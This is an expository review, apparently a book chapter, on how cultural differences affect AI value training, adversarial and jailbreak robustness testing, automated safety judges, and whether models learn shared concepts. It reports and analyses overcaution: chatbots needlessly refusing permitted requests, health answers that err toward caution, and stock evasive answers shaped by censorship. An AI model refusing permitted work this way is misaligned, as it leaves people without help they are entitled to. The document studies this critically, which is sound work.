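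The sample limits what these percentages show. Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four works, including the InstructGPT paper on RLHF by Ouyang and colleagues. They collected 576 citing papers from 2016 to 2024, ranked them by number of citations, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing. They say the 87% is not surprising, since RLHF maximizes a reward by design. The figure for alignment research as a whole could be much lower.

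The people who read the papers also disagreed about many of them. Each paper had two annotators, and Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rows of their own table average about 70%. Agreement was 86% on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles and 84% on utility maximization. It was only 75% on whether a paper defines value, and about 51% on whether it treats values as fixed or changing. Even the higher figures are flattering, because two annotators who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by luck. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 for preferences, 0.37 for utility and 0.22 for definitions. The first two findings are probably right in outline, while the 79% needs more caution. (That researchers with a shared outlook could not agree on what counts as defining a value is some support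 for their complaint that the word is vague.)

### Written principles

Developers can also write down the values they want. Anthropic has its constitution, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on these choices.

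A written principle can include a reason, an exception or the word "never", which a score can't. But Anthropic's 2022 method still ends by turning choices into a single score, so the limits on what one reward can express still apply. The main change is that a few pages of text largely replace the judgments of the human raters used in RLHF. People can debate the text before training begins, and outsiders can read it and object, which they could hardly do with the private judgments of 40 contractors.

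Results so far are mixed on whether the principles survive training. Kutasov and colleagues had some success at Anthropic with documents about the constitution, but the effects of similar documents at OpenAI often faded. Both results concern conduct that almost everyone condemns. A contested principle, such as one about how much weight to give parents' wishes, might be harder to preserve because the original training text contains so many views on it.

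It is also hard to tell which values a finished model has. Smart and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and others, which found that recent language models have coherent value systems and fit utility theory more closely as they become more capable. They ask whether this should surprise anyone, given how developers train the models. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li 2026) cites contrasting evidence from Khan and colleagues, who in 2025 tested the surveys that researchers use to measure models' cultural values. The results were unstable and did not carry over from one set of issues to another, and prompts could not reliably steer a model towards a particular culture. The two studies may be compatible, since a model could make consistent choices between outcomes and still give erratic answers to a questionnaire. But it is still risky to conclude from one survey that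 training has given a model Japanese or American values.

### Making room for disagreement

Pluralistic methods try to preserve disagreement or draw on more of it. The simplest is to recruit more varied raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) defend this by drawing on the philosophy of science to argue that people in different social positions notice different mistakes. Primatologists, for example, long emphasized the role of males in shaping social hierarchies, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. On this view, individual raters need not be balanced, because balance can come from interaction among people who each take a clear stand.

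This is persuasive where raters can be mistaken, as the primatologists were. In a conflict of values, though, adding raters changes whose preferences are counted but not how they are combined. If the team in the job example hired 30 more people who rank B first, C second and A last, B would win by more, but a minority's strong feelings would still give it no extra weight. It still matters who is consulted. Li describes a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI and came up with some that differed from the developers'. Li also warns that such consultation may favour communities that already have the means to organize.

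Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores rather than a single score. An answer that divides raters gets a wide range, and one that everybody finds acceptable gets a narrow one. They tested the method on a set of choices in which half the raters had looked for helpful answers and half for harmless ones, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving forbidden answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time. The best version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom end of its range, did so 13.4% of the time. It recognized helpful answers with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

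The disagreement in that experiment came from two sets of instructions, but the method could also be applied to disagreement between cultures. Judging answers by the bottom of their range is also a moral choice, because it gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least. That helps when the answer is a recipe for poison, but when a woman asks how to leave her religion, the veto may belong to people who think she should not be allowed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each with standards agreed on by the people concerned, than one rule for everyone. The woman's answer would then depend on which system she used and whether she had any say in its standards.

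## Robustness to small perturbations and robustness to forbidden requests

Whatever values a developer trains into a model, testers need to check that it is robust, meaning that it keeps to those values under pressure. Researchers do this in very different ways. Some alter an image slightly and check whether a classifier still identifies what it shows. Others try to persuade a chatbot to do something its developer has forbidden. The image test looks purely mathematical, but testers need a list of what is forbidden before they can start the chatbot test.

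### The worst change within a bound

Norm-bounded robustness concerns the worst that a small change to an input can do. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f a classifier and δ a change to the image. Then:

robust loss = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust loss is the share of images for which at least one allowed change, however rare or contrived, produces a mistake.

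The usual test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as horses, frogs and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard setting, in which each value can move up or down by at most 8 steps, or 8/255 of the full range. That allows up to 17 to the power of 3,072 versions of one photograph, which is too many to test them all.

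Testers can instead search for an altered photograph that fools the classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs, and 75.28% after a standard set of attacks has altered them. A better attack might find failures that these missed.

A certificate removes that doubt by proving that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer. One method tracks the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev's *CTBENCH* (2024) illustrates this with a toy network that computes y = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂). If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. The larger of 0 and that sum lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. The output is therefore never negative for inputs in that range. Real networks are much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10,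 Mao and colleagues achieved a best certified accuracy of about 35% for changes of up to 8/255 and 64% for changes of up to 2/255.

Researchers often report certificates as a radius, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines as the largest change for which the prediction provably stays the same. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have an unlimited radius, so Mao and colleagues count a photograph only if the classifier also labels it correctly. Within these limits, the result is as culture-neutral as any in alignment research. Engineers in Nairobi and Seoul who check the same proof will reach the same verdict, even if they disagree about whether anyone should build image classifiers.

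### What the bound leaves out

They could still disagree about whether it was the right thing to prove. The 8/255 setting uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one colour value. Another common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The leaderboard's Euclidean limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 steps is within the maximum-norm limit, but its Euclidean size is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Changing a single colour value by 127 steps is within the Euclidean limit but almost sixteen times the maximum-norm limit.

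Mathematics doesn't determine which of these changes matters more. A company worried about stickers on road signs and one worried about faint digital noise have reason to choose different norms, wherever they are based. The size of the bound is also a convention. The leaderboard uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

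A more basic difficulty is that the norm is a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same thing. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to handwritten digits that alter what people see, with a bound of 0.4 on a scale from black to white. One researcher altered 50 digits by hand within this bound, and for 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on the same new digit. A computer program designed to make such changes succeeded with 37 out of 100 digits.

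They then showed these images to a model with a certificate guaranteeing at least 87% accuracy on the test digits at the same bound. The model's labels matched people's on 63% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, and it did so even when the digit had changed.

Digits are a special case, because they remain legible under much larger changes than photographs do. But Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in photographs at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Attacks on their best model caused it to mislabel 2,629 of 10,000 photographs. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed these and classified 727 as no longer fitting their original label. Some showed nothing recognizable, while others clearly showed a different animal. The team estimated that people would label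 only about 90% of all the attacked photographs correctly, so no model should be expected to score 100%. The study was small and the researchers served as their own subjects, but readers can check the judgments by looking at the pictures.

A better measure of distance would not easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgment is as hard as solving the original classification task. The same difficulty arises with text, where an allowed change might be deleting a single word. Deleting "not" is as small a change as deleting "very", and only someone who knows the language can tell which is harmless.

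Robustness research depends on human judgment, though not much on human values. That judgment can vary between places. Many Germans write the digit 1 with such a long upstroke that Americans read it as a 7, so a digit reader that is robust in one country might do poorly in the other. But Germans and Americans could settle the matter by asking the writer which number was meant, without debating values.

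### One chatbot, two scores

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer's policy forbids. There is usually no mathematical norm limiting the input, since the attacker may write anything. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers score jailbreak tests. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, reads each request and response and marks the attack as a success or a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attacks marked as successes. The judge only approximates what should be a precise criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy.

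If the policy changes, so does the criterion. Suppose testers send a chatbot 100 requests for help with weapons and 100 requests about politics, such as for a satire on the head of state. It complies with 5 of the weapons requests and 60 of the political ones. One policy forbids only help with weapons, and another forbids both:

| Policy | Forbidden requests the chatbot answered | Permitted requests it refused |
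|---|---|---|
| Weapons only | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Weapons and politics | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | None |

This chatbot is fairly secure under the narrow policy, but it needlessly refuses 40% of permitted requests. Under the broad policy, it makes no needless refusals, but a third of all attacks succeed. If engineers retrain it to answer only 10 political requests, its attack success rate under the broad policy falls to 7.5%, but its needless refusals under the narrow policy rise from 40% to 90%.

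The "None" in the table is a little misleading, because these 200 requests include nothing that the broad policy permits. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test, so testers also need to include permitted requests, such as requests for soup recipes. The 32.5% also depends on the mix of requests. With 400 weapons requests and 100 political ones, the same chatbot would answer 80 of 500, or 16%. Whoever chooses the mix therefore affects the score, even when everyone accepts the policy.

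The two underlying rates, 5% for weapons and 60% for politics, don't depend on which policy anyone prefers. If a laboratory publishes its results by category, readers can combine the results for the categories their own policy forbids.

To interpret an "attack success rate", readers need to know how the laboratory counted successes. Some researchers sample one response per request, while others sample hundreds and record a success if any of them breaks the policy. Both results can be called an attack success rate, but they can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on one try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries.

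Refusals are also an incomplete measure of excessive caution. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* that health answers that always err on the side of safety can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example by encouraging them to keep checking for symptoms. They tested only 21 questions. Two raters found no refusals in a sample of ten responses, so a test that counted refusals there would have missed any answers that reinforced a patient's worries.

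### What the policies forbid

The gap between the two scores would matter little if real policies all forbade the same things. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read the documents line by line and identified 314 specific risks, which they grouped under 45 broader headings.

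Every company's policies covered privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and other criminal activity. All but one of the 13 sets of company documents covered child sexual abuse content, the sale of sexual content, and the celebration of suffering. Baidu's user agreement didn't mention child sexual abuse, but it banned illegal activity in general, so the omission doesn't imply permission. The three governments also shared several concerns, including discrimination, privacy, automated decisions about people, and advice in regulated fields such as medicine and finance.

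More recent evidence points to a similar core. The 2026 agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, prioritizes preventing cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and child sexual abuse material. The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, but their employers seem very unlikely to object to these priorities.

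Other headings appeared only in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the comparison. One was "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests. No policy or regulation from outside China included it. Only OpenAI's 2024 policy listed deterring democratic participation, for example by discouraging people from voting. No company's policy listed harm to workers' rights, but a 2023 US executive order, which a later president revoked, did.

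Companies can forbid different things even under the same heading. Under the heading of celebrating suffering, Cohere's guidelines forbade belittling victims, the French company Mistral forbade denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and the Chinese companies forbade whitewashing wars of aggression. Each rule makes sense given some group's history, but a chatbot could obey any one of them and break the others.

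Some differences between companies' policies are not cultural. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity, presumably because a company that produces only text had less reason to think of it. By 2026 the Singapore agenda was calling for reliable ways to remove models' ability to make such images. Companies also revise their policies often. OpenAI's 2024 version dropped earlier bans on depicting violence and on military uses, so a request that counted as a jailbreak under the 2023 policy might have been ordinary a year later.

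China has since turned its political rules into a detailed test. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, the standard lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, including undermining national unity and social stability. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language the service supports, and must update it at least monthly. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a general AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard.

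Western policies also restrict political content, but to guard against different dangers. The OpenAI policy that Chouldechova and colleagues examined forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including material "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". A leaflet praising the government and aimed at pensioners would break that rule, though a Chinese censor might see nothing wrong with it. The censor would object to an essay calling for the government's overthrow, which the rule would allow unless the essay was part of a campaign.

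### Whether one method serves both policies

Ball and Hackemann's claim that safety techniques also serve censors fits the mathematics of preference training. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the subject of the answers, so raters who choose a refusal over a poem about Tiananmen Square raise the score for refusing just as raters who choose a refusal over a weapons recipe do.

The procedures in the Chinese standard support this. Colville describes requirements to filter training data, to label data in a standard way, and to question the finished model to see whether its answers are "safe". Western developers do all of these things, but they filter out different text, apply different labels and count different answers as safe.

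Finished products also provide some evidence. Colville's group asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a DeepSeek model gave stock answers about the government's work for all ethnic groups and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but added praise for government initiatives. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, the Zhipu model replied that there was no such process. The policy evidently shaped these answers, though we can't tell how from a few questions. The developers may have trained the models to avoid the subject, or the models may have learned from already filtered text.

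These cases suggest that the method can be applied to both policies and works at least partly for each, but they don't show that it works equally well for both. In a more direct test, researchers would take two copies of a model that had no refusal training and train one on the weapons policy and the other on the political policy, with the same number of examples. They would then score each copy against its own policy on both forbidden and permitted requests.

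The political copy might do worse, because it is harder to say which political requests are forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests that another team had used to test models against company policies. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, and that two cases were clearly harmless and seven were borderline. One of the borderline requests asked whether the chatbot could help build an AI system for lobbying, and answering "yes" would not itself be lobbying. The other team had reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category and concluded that the models were failing to uphold an explicit ban.

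### How far automated judges agree

People can't read every response, so laboratories usually have language models judge them. On some tests these judges do about as well as people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two automated judges and three people assess 80 samples. On final responses, the judges agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 84.3% of the time. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the best of four judges matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed a response that people had marked as unsafe. Both studies used only a few annotators, and those in the second were two of its own researchers, so neither study can show whether a judge would agree with people from another society.

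Agreement between language models judging safety depends heavily on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six models the same responses to assess. Some responses answered requests about violence, crime and similar harms, while others gave advice in regulated fields or made automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score. The judges' chance-corrected agreement on whether English responses were safe was 0.60 for the violent and criminal requests and −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for the advice and decisions.

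The raw figures of 92% and 74% are much better, but they are inflated because most judges called nearly all the advice safe. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of it as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all. That policy is defensible, but so is allowing such advice.

The European Union, the United States and China all list advice in regulated fields as a risk, but the judges disagreed about whether particular answers were "safe". Safety is a thick concept of the kind discussed earlier, and a more exact policy might have increased their agreement. They agreed much more on the plainer question of whether the model had refused a violent or criminal request, with an agreement score of 0.90, compared with 0.03 on whether a response to such a request was culturally sensitive.

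Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the names, places and currencies in the requests and expected the safety verdicts to be "culture-agnostic". This is reasonable for a bomb threat but less so for financial advice, because countries have different rules about who may give it. Language also made some difference. The judges' agreement on the safety of the violent and criminal responses was lower in Telugu (0.42) than in English (0.60), although these were translations of the same texts.

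A judge's errors can distort a score in a predictable way. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and u the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

reported rate = t × α + u × (1 − α)

If the chatbot truly helps with 5% of weapons requests, a judge with t = 0.9 and u = 0.05 gives a reported rate of 0.045 + 0.0475, or about 9%, and more than half of the reported successes are false alarms. If the true rate is 60%, as it was for politics, the same judge gives a reported rate of 56%. So even a judge with the same error rates on every subject can nearly double one category's rate while slightly lowering another's.

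The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a judge that applied simple rules scored attacks as successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### What carries over to a new policy

If an American company adapts a Chinese model and receives the developer's test records, it can reuse the training code and the software that runs the tests. It can also keep the formula for correcting a judge's errors, but it has to measure t and u again, because a judge that is good at spotting subversion may be poor at spotting medical malpractice. If the model also classifies images, any certificates remain valid as long as the company cares about the same kind of change.

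An overall attack success rate would be of little use to the company because it combines requests about weapons and politics in proportions that suited someone else. The individual requests and responses are much more useful, because the company can grade them again under its own policy. Many responses that the developer counted as successes, such as the stock answer about Uyghur culture, will then count as needless refusals. Most grades for the answers about weapons will stay the same.

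But the company has no answers to questions that its test left out. A test bank written to protect social order may have no questions about discouraging people from voting, and an American one may have none about national unity. Combining everyone's questions improves coverage. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) does this by basing a safety test on the categories in the AIR comparison. However, an average score across all those categories would measure obedience to a policy that no government or company has adopted.

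Testers who share a definition can still need different questions for each language. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where testers can use one definition for the whole country but need different procedures for English and French. American and Chinese testers could likewise share a definition of child sexual abuse material and use separate questions in each language. For political speech, they would also need separate definitions.

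## Whether models learn the same concepts across architectures and languages

Interpretability researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Suppose a team in Bengaluru finds a pattern of activity that appears in its model whenever someone offers a bribe, and uses it to trigger an alarm. A company in Stockholm wants the same alarm for a different model trained on different text. If every capable learner forms the same concept of a bribe, the company only has to find where its model represents that concept. The company could also use the concept to set a goal, by training the model to avoid anything the model represents as bribery. But if a model's concepts depend on its training text, the company may have to build its own alarm, and a goal defined by "bribery" may mean something different in each model.

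### Why different learners might agree

The natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), is that a wide range of learners will find the same short summaries of the physical world, and that these summaries are the concepts people already use. A short summary can capture everything about a system that matters far away from it, because most of the system's detail makes no difference there. For example, a kettle contains more molecules than anyone could list, but someone in the next room needs to know only roughly how full and how hot it is.

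Wentworth adds that these concepts are the things people care about, which makes them inputs to human values. People who share the concepts can still have different values. A vegetarian and a butcher have the same concept of a cow, so a tool that finds this concept inside a model could be useful to both.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research programme, separates the claim that many learners form similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. It proves several of his theoretical results but criticizes the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. If an experiment found that two networks form similar abstractions, that would support the first claim without confirming the mathematics.

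A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and handles inputs with similar representations in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that as networks grow and train on more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They argue that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and that training favours simple representations.

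They prove convergence for an idealized world. With certain common training methods, the best representation makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a and b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The PMI is zero if they do so exactly as often as they would by chance. If pictures and words both record every event without losing information, the probabilities are the same in both, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on words arrive at the same similarities.

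Culture could affect what models learn by changing those probabilities. Suppose that in two photograph archives, one from Delhi and one from Dublin, 1 picture in 100 shows a bride and 1 in 10 shows a red dress. If the two were independent, 1 picture in 1,000 would show both. If 5 in 1,000 show both in Delhi, the PMI there is ln 5, or about 1.6. If only 1 in 10,000 shows both in Dublin, the PMI is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. A model trained on each archive could learn it accurately, and "bride" would still be close to "red dress" in the Delhi model and far from it in the Dublin one. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both records are of the same events, and these archives record different societies. It also assumes that both records preserve all the information about those events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this often fails, since no picture conveys a sentence like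 "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Counting shared neighbours

To measure how similar two models' representations are, Huh and colleagues give both models the same set of items. If one model takes pictures and the other takes text, the first gets a picture and the second gets its caption. For each item, they list the k other items whose representations are closest to it in each model. The item's score is the number of items on both lists divided by k, and the two models' score is the average over all items.

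If k is 10 and 4 neighbours match, the score is 0.4. Whether that is high depends on the number of items, n. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average. With 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, so 0.4 is about forty times the chance score. With 21 items, the chance score is 10/20, or 0.5, so 0.4 would be worse than chance.

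In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the scores reached only about 0.16. That is about sixteen times the score expected by chance, though it means that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

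### What the re-tests left standing

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities at once, and their chance score rises with the length of the representations relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the larger models are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

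To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole calculation many times. Let τ be the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. Then:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

For example, if τ is 0.3, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.29. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, a popular whole-pattern measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that as models improve, they match more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained networks with random settings scored higher on the whole-pattern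 measure than trained ones, which is another reason to distrust it.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also challenge the neighbour result. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement held steady only when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The link between agreement and ability also levelled off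 in newer language models when they measured ability by reasoning tests.

A bribery alarm depends on the finer arrangement because it must distinguish a bribe from a tip, a fee or a present. For culture, however, the relevant comparison is between two language models, which agree much more closely. Pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of photographs, the models ranked the similarities within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

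But these were descriptions of things in photographs, and the choice of test items affects the result. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) found up to twice as much agreement between vision and language models on pictures where the vision models agreed with each other as on pictures where they disagreed. High average agreement on objects such as cars and dogs is therefore little evidence about whether models agree on concepts such as bribery.

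### Many languages in one network

Much of the evidence about languages comes from multilingual models. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models use English internally, studying Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A language model processes text in successive layers, and normally only the last one produces a word. Wendler and colleagues applied the word-producing step to every layer to see which word would come out if processing stopped there.

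One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the middle layers, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, which overtook it only near the end. The same pattern appeared across a set of 139 Chinese words and in all three sizes of the model. (When the task was just to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese version rose alongside the English one.)

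Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. They favour this over the more obvious explanation, that the model translates everything into English. A model that did so would lose ideas that English has no word for, whereas one working with language-neutral concepts could keep them, perhaps with an English slant.

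In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported more direct evidence of shared concepts on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread site. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and looked for features, patterns of activity that researchers interpret as standing for concepts. They had classed 27 of the features involved as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the main influences on all three answers.

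The researchers then suppressed the features for "opposite" and substituted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, which is good evidence that these features do the same job in all three. However, the substitutes had to be six times their natural strength. The researchers also measured the overlap between the features active in a paragraph and in its translation, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. English was still privileged, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

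Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether models need a dominant language to form representations shared across languages. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In all the 12-layer models, including the one without English, the middle layers were the most multilingual, so the shared region can form without English. They also found some associations specific to one language. In one model, Arabic features linked "qalb" (heart) to its older sense of change, which the English word lacks.

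Other researchers have looked for features specific to one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found such features for ten languages in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Removing the two features most specific to a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had far less effect on the others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features in a small Llama 3.2 model and found 540 specific to one of 15 languages.

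That is about 0.03%, but the other 99.97% are not necessarily universal concepts. To qualify, a feature had to be active in at least 98% of a language's examples and more than 10% of its tokens, and no other language could reach half its rate. A feature for jesa, the Korean rites for dead ancestors, would be inactive in most Korean sentences, so it would fail this test even if it never appeared in another language. The search was suited to finding features that mark text as Korean or Thai, not features for ideas distinctive to people who speak those languages.

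### Shared data or a shared world

A network trained on several languages may use the same features for them because reusing parts saves space. Separate networks have no parts to share, but their training data usually overlap. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out that several major language models learned from parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They trained pairs of small image and language models on data whose overlap they controlled. The more data the two models shared, the more similar their representations tended to be.

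Li and colleagues also kept the data constant and varied the task. They used pictures that each contained a digit and a coloured shape, and trained, for example, one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. The more the two tasks had in common, the more similar the representations became, and shared data and shared tasks together had the strongest effect. Two commercial chatbots might therefore agree because they learned from the same web pages and perform the same task. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data cannot be obtained for today's large models, and that how to separate the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question.

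*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes closest to answering whether models learn the same concepts across languages. It compares models that share no parameters and each learned a single language from a separate collection of text. Their representations of sentences with the same meaning could still be aligned, and the alignment improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. *The Same but Different* compares English and Chinese models, including some trained on only one language, and finds evidence of common internal circuits for grammar.

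This is the best evidence so far that learners can reach similar concepts without sharing text, but it doesn't rule out a shared culture, since Korean and Portuguese newspapers report on the same World Cup and people translate encyclopedia articles between languages. The test sentences also leave out ideas that nobody could translate, because someone has already judged each pair to mean the same thing. Even the better results for related languages are ambiguous, because their speakers often have similar customs as well as similar grammar.

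### From objects to moral terms

If the world makes concepts converge, agreement should be strongest for the concepts it constrains most. Lewis et al. (2023) trained models on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and on English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages (*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*). As predicted, concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones, but both varied with geographical, environmental and cultural distance.

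Words for some social concepts match better across languages than words for physical things. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the semantic neighbours of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best, ahead of words for natural kinds, common actions and manufactured objects. "Uncle" therefore belongs to a better-matched group than "tree", even though being an uncle is at least partly a social fact. Thompson and colleagues note that the best-matched groups have a lot of internal structure. For example, "disgrace" has no position as fixed as that of "seven", which comes between "six" and "eight" in any language that counts that far.

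Two papers have looked for moral concepts inside language models using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these kinds correspond to separate directions in the models' representations, in a pattern that matches human labels. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also reports distinct directions, with an average similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average for a matched set of non-moral concepts was 0.013, so the moral directions seem to have something in common. The second paper tested only one family of models. Both papers took their categories from psychologists, so they can show that a model represents fairness and loyalty separately, but not that every learner would divide morality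 this way.

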